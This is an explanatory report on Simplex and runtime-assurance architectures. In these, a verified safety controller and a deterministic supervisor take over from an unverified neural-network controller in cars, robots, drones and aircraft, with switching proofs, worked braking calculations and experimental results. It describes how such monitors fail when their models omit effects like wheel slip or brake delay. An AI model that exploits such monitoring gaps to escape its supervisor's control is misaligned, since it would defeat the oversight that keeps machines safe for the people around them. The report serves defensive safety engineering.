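# Simplex architectures for AI controllers: how a verified safety controller takes over, and what the second system costs

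## What is a Simplex architecture, and why put one around an AI controller?

A Simplex architecture is a control system design in which two controllers share one machine. A capable controller that nobody has fully verified runs the machine most of the time, and a much simpler, verified controller can bring the machine to safety. Many times a second, a small piece of software selects which controller's command reaches the motors, brakes or control surfaces. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute so that plant operators could try new control software without endangering production. Engineers now put it around neural networks that drive cars, fly aircraft and steer robots.

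The running example in this report is a car driven by an AI. The car's safety controller can only brake to a stop. The AI steers around obstacles and reads road signs, and the safety controller takes over only when the AI is about to put the car where braking could no longer prevent a collision.

### Why engineers cannot verify the network itself

Engineers verify conventional control software by writing down what it must do and then showing, through reviews, tests and sometimes mathematical proof, that the code does it. This works because people wrote the code to meet those requirements, and an inspector can trace each part of it back to one of them. Testing alone could not establish the reliability that aviation demands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites civil aviation's figure for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion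 flight hours, which a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of flying to log.

Engineers can't trace a requirement to a specific part of a large neural network, because training sets millions or billions of numerical weights and no group of them corresponds to a requirement. Often there is no usable requirement either. "Stop for pedestrians" is a rule about people and distances, but the network receives pixels, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies both obstacles, scale and specification, for the large general-purpose models now starting to be used in vehicles and drones.

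Some tools can prove properties of neural networks. An engineer supplies a network, a region of possible inputs and a claim about the output, and the tool tries either to prove the claim for the whole region or to find an input that breaks it. In a common kind of network, each unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so every unit can split the analysis into two cases, and *n* units give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Good tools discard most of these, but size still matters, so *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing tools on scalability and speed. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such methods do not scale to the networks in a modern driving system. It also calls learned components "inherently unverifiable", which goes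 too far because the tools do succeed on small networks, though this makes no practical difference to someone who has to certify a driving network today.

According to *GURU* (2026), a proposal for AI agents in mission-critical engineering, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing their joint process standard for learned components in aviation.

Simplex leaves the network unverified, and the safety proof does not depend on it. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The AI may propose any action, but its proposals reach the machine only while the safety conditions hold. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can therefore retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller they install.

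That controller can be a human pilot instead of an AI. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a Simplex design.

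### Three components and one control cycle

The AI controller is the capable but unverified controller that normally runs the system. The safety controller is the simpler one whose only task is to keep or bring the system to safety. The supervisor is the deterministic component that forwards one of their two commands to the actuators, the parts that physically move the machine. In the car, one cycle runs like this:

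1. Sensors measure the car's speed and its distance to whatever lies ahead. Software turns the readings into an estimate of the car's state, meaning the quantities needed to predict its motion.
2. The AI controller takes in the state, or the raw sensor data, and proposes a command, for example to accelerate.
3. The safety controller computes its own command for the same moment, which in this car is always to brake.
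4. The supervisor uses a mathematical model of the car to predict the state that the AI's command would produce by the next cycle.
5. It checks whether the predicted state belongs to the recoverable set, the states from which the safety controller is guaranteed to keep the car safe from then on.
6. If it does, the AI's command goes to the actuators unchanged. If it does not, the braking command goes instead.

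Steps 4 to 6 follow the basic algorithm that Hobbs and colleagues give for Simplex. They don't test whether the AI drives well. The supervisor lets the car take a wrong turn or drive too slowly in the fast lane, as long as braking one step later could still keep the car safe. Because it doesn't judge the quality of the driving, the supervisor can be simple. It needs a model of how the car moves, but no information about why the AI accelerates.

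The supervisor's check can be quick. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a mobile robot's supervisor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

A safety controller can do more than brake. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, an earlier paper from the same group (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), describes a parcel robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path on a two-metre sidewalk. A network trained by trial and error steers the robot, and the safety controller is a conventional path-following algorithm, so the robot keeps moving along its route after a switch. Hobbs and colleagues call a safety controller a recovery controller if it handles the emergency and returns control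 as soon as it can, and a reversionary controller if it carries on with the rest of the job at lower performance.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The original problem, which did not involve AI, was that plants kept outdated software because replacing it was too risky (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* recounts a case in which a research department had found a process change that improved both yield and quality. The new logic was simple, but the technician who wrote the existing programs had left the company and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production, so the line manager did not want to make the change.

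Their answer was to let new software run the live plant with a trusted controller ready to take over. One prototype used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. The developers invited audiences to rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

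In 2001 Sha restated the idea more generally in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", with an argument about where developers should spend limited effort. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, reads it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, started from the observation that formally verifying all of a machine's control software is often impractical, whereas the original case for the design had rested on upgrades.

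Early work put neural networks in the supervisor, which now looks like the wrong place for them. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used them in the switching rule to help select which controller should act, and tried the method on the depth control of a submerged vessel. The current arrangement keeps the learned part out of the supervisor. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), a neural network drives a rover through obstacles, and the certified parts are the supervisor and a safety controller that only brakes. In the traditional design, the safety controller stayed in charge permanently once it had taken over. Phan and colleagues instead retrained the network while the safety controller was driving and then gave control back.

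Later versions apply the architecture more broadly. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey, describes its extension to groups of machines, each running its own safety mechanism. Zheng and colleagues use "controller" to mean a whole chain of learned perception, reasoning and planning.

### Voting, filtering and raising an alarm

The standard protection in the 1990s was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. This works when one computer breaks, but not when the software has a bug, because every copy makes the same mistake at the same time. Sha and colleagues described a second problem, which they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

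Having separate teams write the copies helps less than one might hope. In the well-known experiment that Knight and Leveson defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Simplex does not require its two controllers to agree. The AI and the brakes will give different commands nearly all the time, and the only requirement both must meet is safety. Sha and colleagues compared this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which work less well than a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive.

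When the supervisor flags a command as unsafe, Simplex replaces it with the safety controller's command, while a filter, which machine learning researchers often call a shield, modifies it, usually as little as possible. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the command closest to the AI's that keeps the system safe. If the AI commands hard acceleration, a filter might allow gentle acceleration where Simplex would apply the brakes.

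Intervening more gently takes more computation, and papers disagree about how gentle filters are. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter, the rapid flipping of commands near a safety boundary, with switching, and present filters as the smooth alternative. Jäger and colleagues (2026) attribute chatter to filters. They see the drawback of Simplex as confining the AI to the safety controller's certified region.

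Engineers can also combine correction and switching. Zheng and colleagues suggest correcting individual actions when the violation is local and switching when the problem is more serious. Bansal and colleagues' design first sends the violated constraints back to the AI for a new proposal, and overrides the AI only if that proposal also fails.

A monitor that only raises an alarm relies on someone else to act. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues distinguish runtime verification, which checks a property during operation and may simply alert a user, from runtime assurance, which builds the check into the system to guarantee something about the system as a whole. The F-16 had both. A cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told the pilot to pull up, and the instructor radioed three times, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond.

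### Names in different industries

Hobbs and colleagues note that people in many fields have reinvented the idea independently. As a result, it has several names. Runtime assurance, common in aviation and space work, is the broadest term and covers filters as well as Simplex. People who build automated vehicles often speak of a doer and a checker. The terms commander and monitor come from avionics, where the monitor typically computes the command a second time and disconnects the commander if the results differ. A system described this way may or may not have a simpler safety controller behind the pair.

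| Vocabulary | AI controller | Safety controller | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex papers | advanced, complex or high-performance controller | baseline or high-assurance controller | decision module |
| Runtime assurance | primary controller | backup, recovery or reversionary controller | monitor and decision logic |
| Doer/checker | doer | a separate fallback, often one that stops the vehicle | checker |
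| Commander/monitor | commander | another channel or a backup mode | monitor |

The term "baseline controller" is especially ambiguous. Phan and colleagues use it for the safety controller, but Hobbs and colleagues found it used in the literature for the unverified one.

### What "deterministic" and "verified" leave open

A deterministic supervisor makes the same decision whenever it receives the same state and proposed command, so its behaviour is predictable and can be analysed. The decision can still be wrong. If the sensor reports that a wall is forty metres away when it is twenty, the supervisor will make the same mistake every time.

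"Verified" has a similarly narrow meaning. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which establishes that it meets its users' needs. Engineers usually verify a mathematical model of the system. Slagel and colleagues at NASA did this for a vehicle much like the braking car. The vehicle approaches a wall, and its safety controller brakes at a fixed rate. The only thing they assumed about the main controller was that its acceleration never exceeds a known bound. Using software that checks every step of a proof, they proved that the vehicle never comes closer to the wall than a set distance. The proof assumes that the brakes are perfect and the vehicle travels in a straight line.

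A Simplex guarantee normally rests on a list of assumptions like these:

- The supervisor knows the true state of the system. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to all of it, and they warn that reconstructing missing parts from past observations is error-prone.
- The model covers what the machine can actually do. Hobbs and colleagues concede that real systems rarely, if ever, follow their models exactly. Engineers can allow for bounded disturbances, but a breakdown may go beyond them: Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, note that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so that the original design may no longer work.
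- The actuators carry out the command. A car whose safety controller can only brake has nothing left if the brakes fail.
- The system starts in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe.
- The supervisor runs often enough. Slagel and colleagues discovered the limit on the time between checks for their vehicle only while working on the proof.
- Faults in the AI's software cannot spread. Sha and colleagues gave the controllers separate memory, and proposed giving the safety software higher priority on the processor so that a runaway program could not starve it of computing time.
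- The safety requirement names the right dangers. The predecessor of the system by Bansal and colleagues guarantees that the car detects certain obstacles, not that it knows what they are.

Sensors cause problems even in a laboratory. Small cars at the University of Illinois used a vision system to locate one another, and they sometimes collided. Crenshaw rebuilt the vision system as a Simplex design and added a confidence level for each car's position, so that other software could stop any car whose position was uncertain. In trials, the new system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

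## How does the supervisor know when to take over, and when to hand back?

The supervisor has to take over while the safety controller can still keep the machine safe, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Engineers work out when to switch from the set of states the safety controller can recover from and how far the machine can move before the supervisor's next decision takes effect. The test for handing control back has to be stricter than the test for leaving the AI in control, or the two controllers would keep alternating.

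### Safe states and recoverable states

A state is safe, or "admissible" in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), if it breaks no safety requirement at that moment. A car ten metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s is safe by this definition because it has not hit anything, but its brakes could not stop it in time. The supervisor must therefore take over before the state becomes unsafe.

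The recoverable set is a smaller set within the safe states. If the safety controller takes over anywhere inside it, the machine stays inside it from then on. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set of safe states with this property. Engineers rarely know the largest set, so they use a smaller set of safe states for which they can prove the same property. This is still safe, but the AI loses control earlier than it needs to.

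The braking car's state consists of its speed *v* and its gap *d* to an obstacle that stands still. With a braking rate *b*, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its recoverable set contains every state in which

d ≥ v²/(2b).

While the car brakes at this rate, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the inequality still holds when the car stops.

The forward switching condition is the test that triggers the switch from the AI to the safety controller. It must be true whenever the AI's command could take the machine out of the recoverable set. If it is also true for some harmless commands, these false alarms reduce performance but not safety.

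Phan and colleagues list several ways to build the test. The supervisor can simulate the AI's command for one step, or compute all the states the machine could reach in one step. It can also shrink the recoverable set by the farthest the machine can move in one step, and check only whether the current state is inside the smaller set. Jäger and colleagues used the last method for their parcel robot in 2025. The robot moves at up to 1 m/s and its controller runs every 0.05 seconds, so it can travel 0.05 metres between checks. They therefore reduced the switching limit from 0.681 to 0.631 metres off the path.

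### The safety theorem

Let T be the time between two checks and δ the delay before a decision affects the machine. At each check, the supervisor lets the AI have control only if every state the machine could reach in the next T + δ seconds is recoverable, whatever commands the two controllers give in that time. Otherwise, the supervisor engages the safety controller.

The theorem is that a machine which starts in the recoverable set, with the safety controller engaged, never enters an unsafe state. The proof goes by induction, from each check to the next:

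1. At the start, the machine is in the recoverable set and the safety controller keeps it there. The AI gets control only after a check succeeds.
2. Suppose the AI has control and the next check succeeds. The machine then stays in the recoverable set for at least T + δ seconds, which is until the decision after that one can take effect.
3. Suppose the check fails instead. The AI's commands still move the machine for another δ seconds. The previous check took place T seconds earlier and covered T + δ seconds, so it already covered this delay. The machine is therefore still in the recoverable set when the safety controller takes over.
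4. From there the safety controller never leaves the set. Since the set contains no unsafe state, the machine stays safe.

The proof uses nothing about the AI except the physical limits on its commands, such as the greatest acceleration the engine can produce.

### The braking car in numbers

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by at least 5 m/s², and the AI can accelerate it by at most 2 m/s². The supervisor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. Once they respond, stopping from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

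If the supervisor leaves the AI in control now, its next decision comes 0.1 seconds later and takes effect 0.2 seconds after that. The supervisor has to assume that the AI accelerates as hard as it can for the whole 0.3 seconds:

1. The speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.3 = 20.6 m/s.
2. The car covers 20 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 6.09 metres.
3. Braking from 20.6 m/s takes 20.6²/(2 × 5) = 42.44 metres.
4. Together that makes 48.53 metres.

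The supervisor must therefore switch as soon as a check finds a gap of less than about 48.5 metres. In general, with *a* for the AI's greatest acceleration and t = T + δ, the required gap is

v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b).

Suppose a check finds a gap of 48.6 metres. The AI keeps control and accelerates. At the next check the gap is 46.59 metres, which is too short, so the supervisor orders braking. When the brakes respond 0.2 seconds later, the car is travelling at 20.6 m/s with 42.51 metres left, and it stops about 7 centimetres short of the obstacle. If the supervisor had used the plain stopping distance and left the AI in control at 40 metres, the car could have hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

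Slower checking makes the required gap much longer:

| | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the next decision takes effect | 0.3 s | 0.7 s |
| Speed by then | 20.6 m/s | 21.4 m/s |
| Distance covered by then | 6.09 m | 14.49 m |
| Braking distance from that speed | 42.44 m | 45.80 m |
| Required gap | 48.53 m | 60.29 m |

The extra 0.4 seconds adds nearly 12 metres to the required gap, although the car, its brakes and the AI are the same. If the supervisor could rely on the AI not to accelerate, 46 metres would be enough with the faster checks. These figures assume the supervisor measures the gap exactly, so any error in perceiving the obstacle has to be added.

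### Computing the set for a linear system

Most machines have too many state variables for this kind of hand calculation. For linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, engineers can compute a recoverable set in advance. Many machines are approximately linear near their normal operating point. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the standard method, which engineers have used for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16.

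The method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state an energy-like number. The number is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling while the safety controller is in control.

Take a cart on a straight track that must stay within one metre of the centre. Its position is *x* and its velocity *v*, in metres and seconds, and the safety controller gives it the acceleration −x − v, which pulls it towards the centre and damps its motion. One Lyapunov function for this cart is

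V = 1.5x² + xv + v².

Under the safety controller, V falls at the rate x² + v². On a chart of position against velocity, the states with V at or below a fixed value fill an ellipse. The cart cannot leave the ellipse, because V would have to rise. The largest such ellipse that keeps the cart within one metre of the centre is V ≤ 1.25, so this can serve as the recoverable set.

Apart from allowing a margin for the time between checks, the supervisor now only has to put the cart's position and velocity into the formula for V. If the cart is 0.8 metres from the centre and moving inwards at 0.6 m/s, V is 0.84 and the AI may keep control. If it is moving outwards at the same speed from the same place, V is 1.8 and the safety controller must take over.

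With more state variables the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and a computer looks for the largest one that fits. It usually designs the safety controller at the same time. Write the system as x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x is now the list of all state variables, x⁺ is the next state and u is the command. The safety controller is u = −Kx, and the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx. The computer has to find the matrices K and P under these conditions:

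- (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) ≤ (1 − α)P, which means that V falls by at least the fraction α in every step.
- aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ b² for every safety limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b, which means that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 does not cross that limit.

The first condition is hard to solve directly because it contains products of K and P. Substituting Q = P⁻¹ and Z = KQ turns both conditions into linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is also the best overall.

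The basic method guarantees that the machine recovers eventually, but not by any particular time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) adds a deadline by calculating how large α must be. To halve the distance from the target within ten steps, for example, V must fall by about 13% per step. The formula leaves out a factor for the shape of the ellipsoid, so a long, thin one may need a faster decrease. If the deadline is too strict, no controller satisfies all the conditions and the designer has to allow more time.

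*Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) accounts for disturbances such as gusts of wind. A solver finds an ellipsoid and a backup controller together, so that the controller keeps the machine's state inside the ellipsoid despite any disturbance up to a known size.

Ellipsoids are convenient, but they exclude some states from which the safety controller could recover. For example, a cart that is 0.8 metres out and moving outwards at 0.6 m/s fails the test, even though the safety controller would stop it at about 0.94 metres, within the limit.

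### Nonlinear machines

A car is nonlinear because its sideways motion depends on the sine of its heading, so a linear model is accurate only for small angles. No general formula gives the recoverable set of a nonlinear machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which puts a deep-learning controller inside a Simplex design, estimates the set numerically by fitting the largest possible ellipsoid by volume. The supervisor in that design switches when the state leaves the ellipsoid, which is slightly later than the theorem allows, so the design relies on the true recoverable set being larger than the estimate.

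A barrier certificate is a function that separates the recoverable states from the unsafe ones. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't have to fall everywhere, but the safety controller must never let it rise through zero. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) starts from a Lyapunov ellipse and improves it step by step, for a controller that keeps the voltage of a solar power unit within limits.

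In reachability analysis, a program takes a small block of starting states and computes a tube that encloses every path the machine could follow from there under the safety controller. If the whole tube stays within the safety limits and ends in a region already known to be stable, every state in the block is recoverable. If not, the program divides the block and tests each piece. The method doesn't need a single function for the whole recoverable set, so the set can have almost any shape.

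Jäger and colleagues used this method for their 2026 robot. They first computed an ellipsoid in which the safety controller is stable, and then used reachability analysis to find the surrounding states from which the robot returns to it without straying more than a metre from its path. They did this separately for different curvatures of the path, because the robot can recover from different states on a left bend and a right bend. The calculation took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the safety controller. During the drive, the supervisor only looks up the sets for the bends ahead. (Some designs instead compute reachable states while the machine is running.)

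Simulating many individual paths is easier, but it can miss the worst one. From about 1.2 million simulations of the 2025 robot, the group concluded that the safety controller should never let it stray more than 0.681 metres. In later trials on a track with sharp corners, the robot strayed 0.936 metres, which was within its one-metre limit but beyond the supposed worst case.

A proved set is guaranteed safe only for the model used in the proof. In 4,000 simulated runs with that model, Jäger and colleagues replaced the AI with a conventional path-following controller and reversed its steering for three seconds. The supervisor looked only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead, and the 2026 robot stayed within its limit in every run. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed by as much as 11 metres. Looking ten steps ahead prevented most violations, but only a look-ahead of 15 steps, or 0.75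 seconds, kept the robot safe in every set-up. The proof had left out wheel slip, limits on acceleration and the delay in the motors, much as the 40-metre stopping distance leaves out the brake delay. Jäger and colleagues found the longer look-ahead by trial, and they propose adding these effects to the model so that a proof can cover them.

### What NASA's machine-checked framework proves

A handwritten proof can contain mistakes, especially about timing. Slagel and colleagues at NASA therefore checked the general Simplex argument with a proof assistant, the same software they used for the vehicle approaching a wall. The general result works for any machine for which an engineer can prove three things:

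- At the start, the machine is safe, and either the condition that the supervisor monitors is true or the safety controller is able to take over.
- From any safe state, the machine stays safe while the AI is in control. If the monitored condition becomes false, the safety controller is still able to take over when the supervisor notices, at most one checking interval later.
- Whenever the safety controller takes over in such a state, it keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

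The proof assistant then guarantees that the whole system is always safe.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) applies the result to uncrewed aircraft. In one example, a drone follows another and must not come too close. The proof shows that the supervisor must check at least once in the time the follower needs to slow from its highest speed to its lowest.

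In another example, an AI flies a fixed-wing aircraft inside a circular area. When the aircraft leaves the circle, the safety controller turns it back towards the centre. A warning zone surrounds the circle and must be wide enough for the distance flown in one checking interval plus the diameter of the widest turn. For an aircraft that flies at up to 28 m/s, turns at half a radian per second and is checked twice a second, the zone would have to be about 126 metres wide, with 112 metres for the turn and only 14 for the checking interval.

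The drone paper also proves two rules about handing control back. The first guarantees that the system stays safe if the AI regains control only when the monitored condition is true again. The second shows that, after the condition fails, at least one possible run makes it true again, which is weaker than showing that every run will.

Neither rule prevents the supervisor from switching rapidly between the two controllers. In the circular-area example, the supervisor takes control from the AI and gives it back at the same circle. An aircraft that kept crossing that circle would keep changing controllers, and the proof would still hold.

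### Handing control back

In early Simplex designs, according to Phan and colleagues, the main controller stayed disabled after an intervention until a person enabled it again. This suited software upgrades, where an intervention probably meant the new program had a bug that someone should look at. But an AI driver may make one mistake at a difficult junction and then drive well for the next hour, and a car that stayed in its safety mode would never finish the trip.

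Returning control as soon as the forward switching condition is no longer true works badly because control can switch back and forth repeatedly. When the braking car slows from 20 to 19 m/s, it uses up 3.9 metres of the gap but reduces the required gap by 4.3 metres. After enough braking, the car is just on the permitted side of the limit and still heading for the obstacle. The AI gets control back, accelerates as before and immediately loses it again. The car remains safe, since every check still applies, but it lurches and wears out its brakes.

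The supervisor can avoid rapid switching by using two limits. It takes control from the AI controller at the outer limit and returns it only when the machine is well inside the inner one. Between the limits, the active controller stays in charge, so the supervisor has to keep track of which one is active. The barrier-certificate design uses this as one input to its decision. Engineers call the two-limit method hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

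Phan and colleagues used an inner limit for a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. At full speed the rover needs 0.41 metres of clear space to remain recoverable. The AI gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that the supervisor will not have to intervene in the next four steps.

They also describe a look-ahead condition, in which the supervisor simulates the AI's driving for some time into the future and returns control only if it would not have to intervene. A more cautious version assumes the AI will do the worst it can, which for the braking car means accelerating fully. At 10 m/s, the supervisor would take over from the car's AI at a gap of 14.3 metres. To return control at that speed, it would need a gap of 49.6 metres, so that the AI could accelerate fully for two seconds without triggering another intervention.

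The choice between these conditions affects whether the machine can make progress, but it does not affect safety, provided that control never returns to the AI when the forward condition is already true. If the rover's safety controller only stopped the rover, the rover could stay next to an obstacle forever, with too little clear space for the AI to resume. After stopping, the controller therefore turns the rover to a random safe heading and drives it until it has enough room.

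A fixed waiting time is simpler but can keep the safety controller in charge longer than necessary. In the 2025 robot, Jäger and colleagues set a minimum of 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery they had seen in simulation, even if the robot was back on its path much sooner. The 2026 version replaced the wait with an inner ellipsoid. Shrinking the ellipsoid by a further 10% or 20% made no consistent difference, because the forward limit was already far enough away. The deep-learning design from 2025 also uses an inner region, and its developers chose the size by experiment.

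### Retraining the AI after an intervention

Returning control to the AI does little good if it will make the same mistake again, so the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network. While the safety controller drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulator works out what each command would have done in the next step, and the training program penalises those that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

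The rover's network began with five million steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting points. The supervisor intervened in 456 of these runs, which gave the training program about 71,000 opportunities to update the network. To measure the effect, they tested the network without the safety controller from another 1,000 starting points:

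| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 970 |

Another three million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining concentrated on situations in which the network had failed, while ordinary training mostly covered situations the network could already handle.

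The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its safety controller can only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already delivered. The supervisor therefore has to predict whether the patient's blood sugar would fall too low even without another dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The supervisor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested alone, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one in none.

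These are large improvements, but the conditions were favourable. The rover's obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the pancreas network was weak to begin with, so it had a lot of room to improve. Retraining does not prove anything about the network. After 71,000 updates, the rover's network still gave unrecoverable commands in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it needed the supervisor.

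How the network learns from an intervention also affects how safe its later commands are. In another experiment with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one and trained the network on the replacement. Without its supervisor, this network gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. A network penalized in training for its own unrecoverable commands gave none. The first network had never been trained on the consequences of its mistakes, because the safety controller had always corrected them.

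### Deciding whether the danger has passed

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) bases the return of control on what is likely to happen next, including changes in weather and traffic and sensor failures, because a car can be far from every obstacle and still have a blocked camera. Taking control away from the AI has to be fast, so a small neural network estimates the risk of a collision at once. Returning control can wait because the safety controller is driving in the meantime, so a planner has time to simulate 500 possible futures, which takes about a second. The planner weighs speed against safety and penalizes switching too often.

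They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. One alternative never returned control to the AI. The other, a "greedy" version, returned it whenever that looked best at the moment. The table gives the median travel time, with the number of failed runs in brackets, and the average number of times control returned to the AI:

| Track | One-way switching | Greedy two-way switching | Dynamic simplex | Returns to the AI, greedy / dynamic |
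|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city centre | 251 s (0) | 129 s (2) | 152 s (1) | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| 2, suburb | none finished (30) | 108 s (0) | 111 s (0) | 1.5 / 0.7 |
| 3, motorway | 565 s (1) | 427 s (1) | 362 s (0) | 4.7 / 3.0 |
| 4, tunnel | 146 s (0) | 117 s (0) | 106 s (0) | 2.4 / 1.5 |

Dynamic simplex cut travel time by between a quarter and two fifths compared with one-way switching on the three tracks where one-way switching worked. Its planner had the clearest advantage over the greedy version when Luo and colleagues permanently blocked the central camera partway through a run. The greedy version kept returning control to a network whose camera input was now impaired, and it failed in 33 of 120 runs, compared with 6 for dynamic simplex.

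The suburban track shows what happens without a verified safety controller. The autopilot used as the safety controller failed in all 30 runs when it drove alone. One-way switching also failed every time, because it handed the car to this autopilot and never switched back. The decision to switch away from the AI also relied on a learned estimate rather than a computed recoverable set. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not verifiable and say that a real vehicle would need separate safety checks.

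Later work has combined handing back control with computed sets. In their 2026 road test, Jäger and colleagues let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot for three laps of an urban track. The safety controllers stepped in three times, for about a second at most, not counting extra switches triggered by breaks in the planned path at the start and finish. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

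## Can safety be checked during operation instead of proved beforehand?

The methods described so far mostly compute the recoverable set before the machine starts. That works for a cart or a small robot, but for a machine with many state variables, the result is often very cautious or the calculation never finishes. The alternative is to do part of the proof while the machine runs, so that the supervisor only has to analyze the current state and the command the AI has just proposed.

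### The limits of a set computed in advance

The most direct way to find the recoverable set is to simulate the safety controller from a grid of starting states. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, calculated how long this would take for a machine with 11 state variables. With 100 values per variable, there are 10²² starting states, and simulating them at a microsecond each would take 317 million years. A one-year calculation could cover about 17 values per variable, or roughly one every 20 degrees for an angle.

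Ellipsoids need no grid, but they can fit badly when there are many variables. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, while a ten-dimensional ball fills about 0.25% of the box around it. If the true recoverable set is roughly box-shaped and there are ten variables, an ellipsoid inside it misses nearly all of it.

Reachability analysis can follow the true shape of the safe set more closely, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that no algorithm can compute the exact reachable states of every machine that mixes continuous motion with discrete modes. Tools therefore overestimate which states the machine could reach, and the errors accumulate, which shrinks the set of states they can prove safe.

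Proving safety beforehand also requires a safety controller simple enough to analyse. This rules out some good candidates, such as neural networks and model-predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. The solver may return a poor plan, and engineers can rarely prove that it won't.

### Real-time reachability

Bak and colleagues kept the ellipsoid but let the AI take the machine outside it, provided the supervisor can prove that the safety controller would bring the machine back without breaking a limit on the way. This proof only has to cover the time until the machine returns, because the ellipsoid's own proof covers everything after that.

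The supervisor's model applies the AI's command for one control cycle and the safety controller's commands from then on. The calculation runs like this:

1. Draw a small box around the current state.
2. Use the model to find the fastest that each side of the box could move outwards.
3. Move the sides accordingly for a short time step. The new box contains every state the machine could have reached.
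4. Repeat until the end of the period being checked, so that a chain of boxes encloses every possible path.
5. Accept the command if no box touches an unsafe state and the last box lies inside the ellipsoid.
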